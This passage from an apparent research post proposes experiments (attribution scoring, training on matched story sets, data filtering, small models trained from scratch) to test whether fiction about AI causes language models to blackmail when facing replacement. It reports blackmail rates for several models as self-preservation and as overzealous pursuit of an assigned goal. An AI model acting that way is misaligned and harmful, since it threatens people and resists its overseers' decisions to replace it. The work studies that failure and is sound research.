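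In the table of blackmail rates, Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell from 79% to 25% when it had no assigned goal, and GPT-4.1's fell to zero. A general fear of shutdown learned from fiction should have operated with or without the goal. Much of these two models' blackmail therefore seems to come from pursuing an instruction too hard. Post-training could easily encourage this, although science fiction also contains machines that behave this way. Claude Opus 4's rate was 86% without the goal, which fits the self-preservation explanation much better.

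### Testing the claim

Any test has to use the Claude 4 base models or new experimental ones, because every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on blackmail. Only Anthropic can run the first three tests below on Claude. Anthropic should measure blackmail with and without the assigned goal, and record other harmful acts.

It also needs more than 100 responses per model. At a rate of 65%, the standard error from sampling 100 responses is $\sqrt{0.65\times0.35/100}$, or 4.8 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models is 6.7 points. With 500 responses per model, the standard error of the difference falls to 3 points. Variation between training runs adds to this error.

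A useful control throughout would be a human version of the scenario, with the same emails but Alex as an employee about to lose his job. If the blackmail comes from science fiction, changing that fiction should affect the AI version more than the human one.

#### Attribution

The least expensive test is to score the existing training data. For each of $Q$ variants of the scenario $x_q$, researchers would take a blackmail email $b_q$ and a matched email $h_q$ that mentions the affair and the shutdown but makes no threat. The measure of behaviour would be

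$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\big[\log p_\theta(b_q\mid x_q)-\log p_\theta(h_q\mid x_q)\big].$$

Researchers would then compare the average influence of equal-sized samples of fiction about hostile AIs, fiction about loyal AIs, essays on AI risk, stories about human blackmailers, and Claude's own post-training data.

The result would support Anthropic's explanation if fiction about hostile AIs raised $f$ more than the other groups did, and if that lead shrank in the human version of the scenario. It would count against the explanation if stories about human blackmailers raised $f$ as much, or if post-training examples dominated. Attribution often disagrees with retraining, so neither result should settle the question, but either would help decide which documents to use in the later tests.

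#### Comparison documents

The next test would repeat the experiment with 14 million tokens of stories, using several kinds of story. Each copy of the base model would train on one kind and then go through the same safety training, without tools. The explanations predict different changes in the blackmail rate.

| Stories about | If the source is fiction about AI | If the source is stories about people | If any extra fiction helps |
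|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AIs | Rises | Little change | Falls |
| AIs in neutral roles | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| Well-behaved AIs | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Human blackmailers | Little change | Rises | Falls |
| People who behave well under threat | Little change | Falls | Falls |

The rows about neutral AIs and well-behaved people are the most informative. If either kind of story lowered blackmail as much as stories about well-behaved AIs, Anthropic's original result would no longer be evidence that the behaviour came from the way fiction portrays AI. If neither did, Anthropic's case for that explanation would be considerably stronger.

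If the stories about hostile AIs had no effect, the result would be as ambiguous as OpenAI's, because the base model was already trained on so many of them. A clear rise in blackmail would show only that such stories can cause it.

#### Late filtering

The remaining tests remove data. Anthropic could resume pretraining from a late checkpoint, with fiction about AI removed from the rest of the data, and then rerun Claude 4's post-training. A control run would remove the same amount of other fiction, and another would remove stories about human blackmailers.

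If removing the AI fiction reduced blackmail clearly more than the control did, this would be the first direct evidence that such fiction contributed to the behaviour. If blackmail fell only when the human stories were removed, that would support the critics. If nothing changed, the fiction late in training was not needed for the behaviour, but the model might already have learned enough from earlier data.

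A further run should also remove reviews, summaries and jokes that repeat the plots. If only this wider removal affected the blackmail behaviour, text about AI would be contributing to it, but fiction alone would not explain it.

#### A small model without AI fiction

The most expensive test is to train small models from scratch on four versions of one corpus: one with both fiction and other text about AI, one with only the fiction, one with only the other text, and one with neither. Tice and colleagues used a filter that removed both kinds of text at once, so they couldn't measure the effect of each separately. If each model took as much compute as theirs, training three seeds on each version would take 240,000 H100 hours, or about $420,000.

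The models would have to understand the scenario. Researchers could shorten it to a few emails and ask for one reply, but they would first need to confirm that a model trained on the full corpus blackmails more often when it faces replacement than when it does not. They should also avoid using transcripts written by Claude in post-training, because these could pass on Claude's traits.

Suppose models trained on the full corpus blackmail 60% of the time. If removing only the fiction about AI lowers the rate to 20%, while removing only the other text about AI leaves it near 60%, that would strongly support Anthropic's explanation. If the rate falls only when both are removed, either one was enough to produce the behaviour, and the fiction was not necessary. If models that have read almost nothing about AI still blackmail about 60% of the time, the explanation is wrong for these models, and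 stories about people or the pursuit of an assigned goal would be more likely causes.

A small model might learn to blackmail from different material than Claude did. Running the comparison-document test on both would give some evidence of whether it does. If the same kinds of story raise and lower the rate of blackmail in both, the small model's results are more likely to apply to Claude.
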